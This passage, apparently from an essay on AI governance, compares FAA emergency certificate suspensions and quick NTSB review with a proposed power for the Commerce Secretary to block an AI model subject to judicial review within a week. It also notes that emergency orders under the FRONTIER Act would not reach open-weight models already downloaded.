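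Aviation law combines fast orders with early outside review. The FAA can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency was real, and the board has five days to decide. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Secretary block a model on Friday night but require a judge to review the evidence within a week. The Secretary could still use the power in Larkfield's case, and a company facing a political order would not have to wait six weeks for an independent review.

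An emergency order would come too late for a model whose weights were already public. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would cover modified copies of the model but would not bind people who had downloaded it independently. Officials would therefore have to act before an open-weight model's release, when they would have no evidence from public use and would depend almost entirely on tests.
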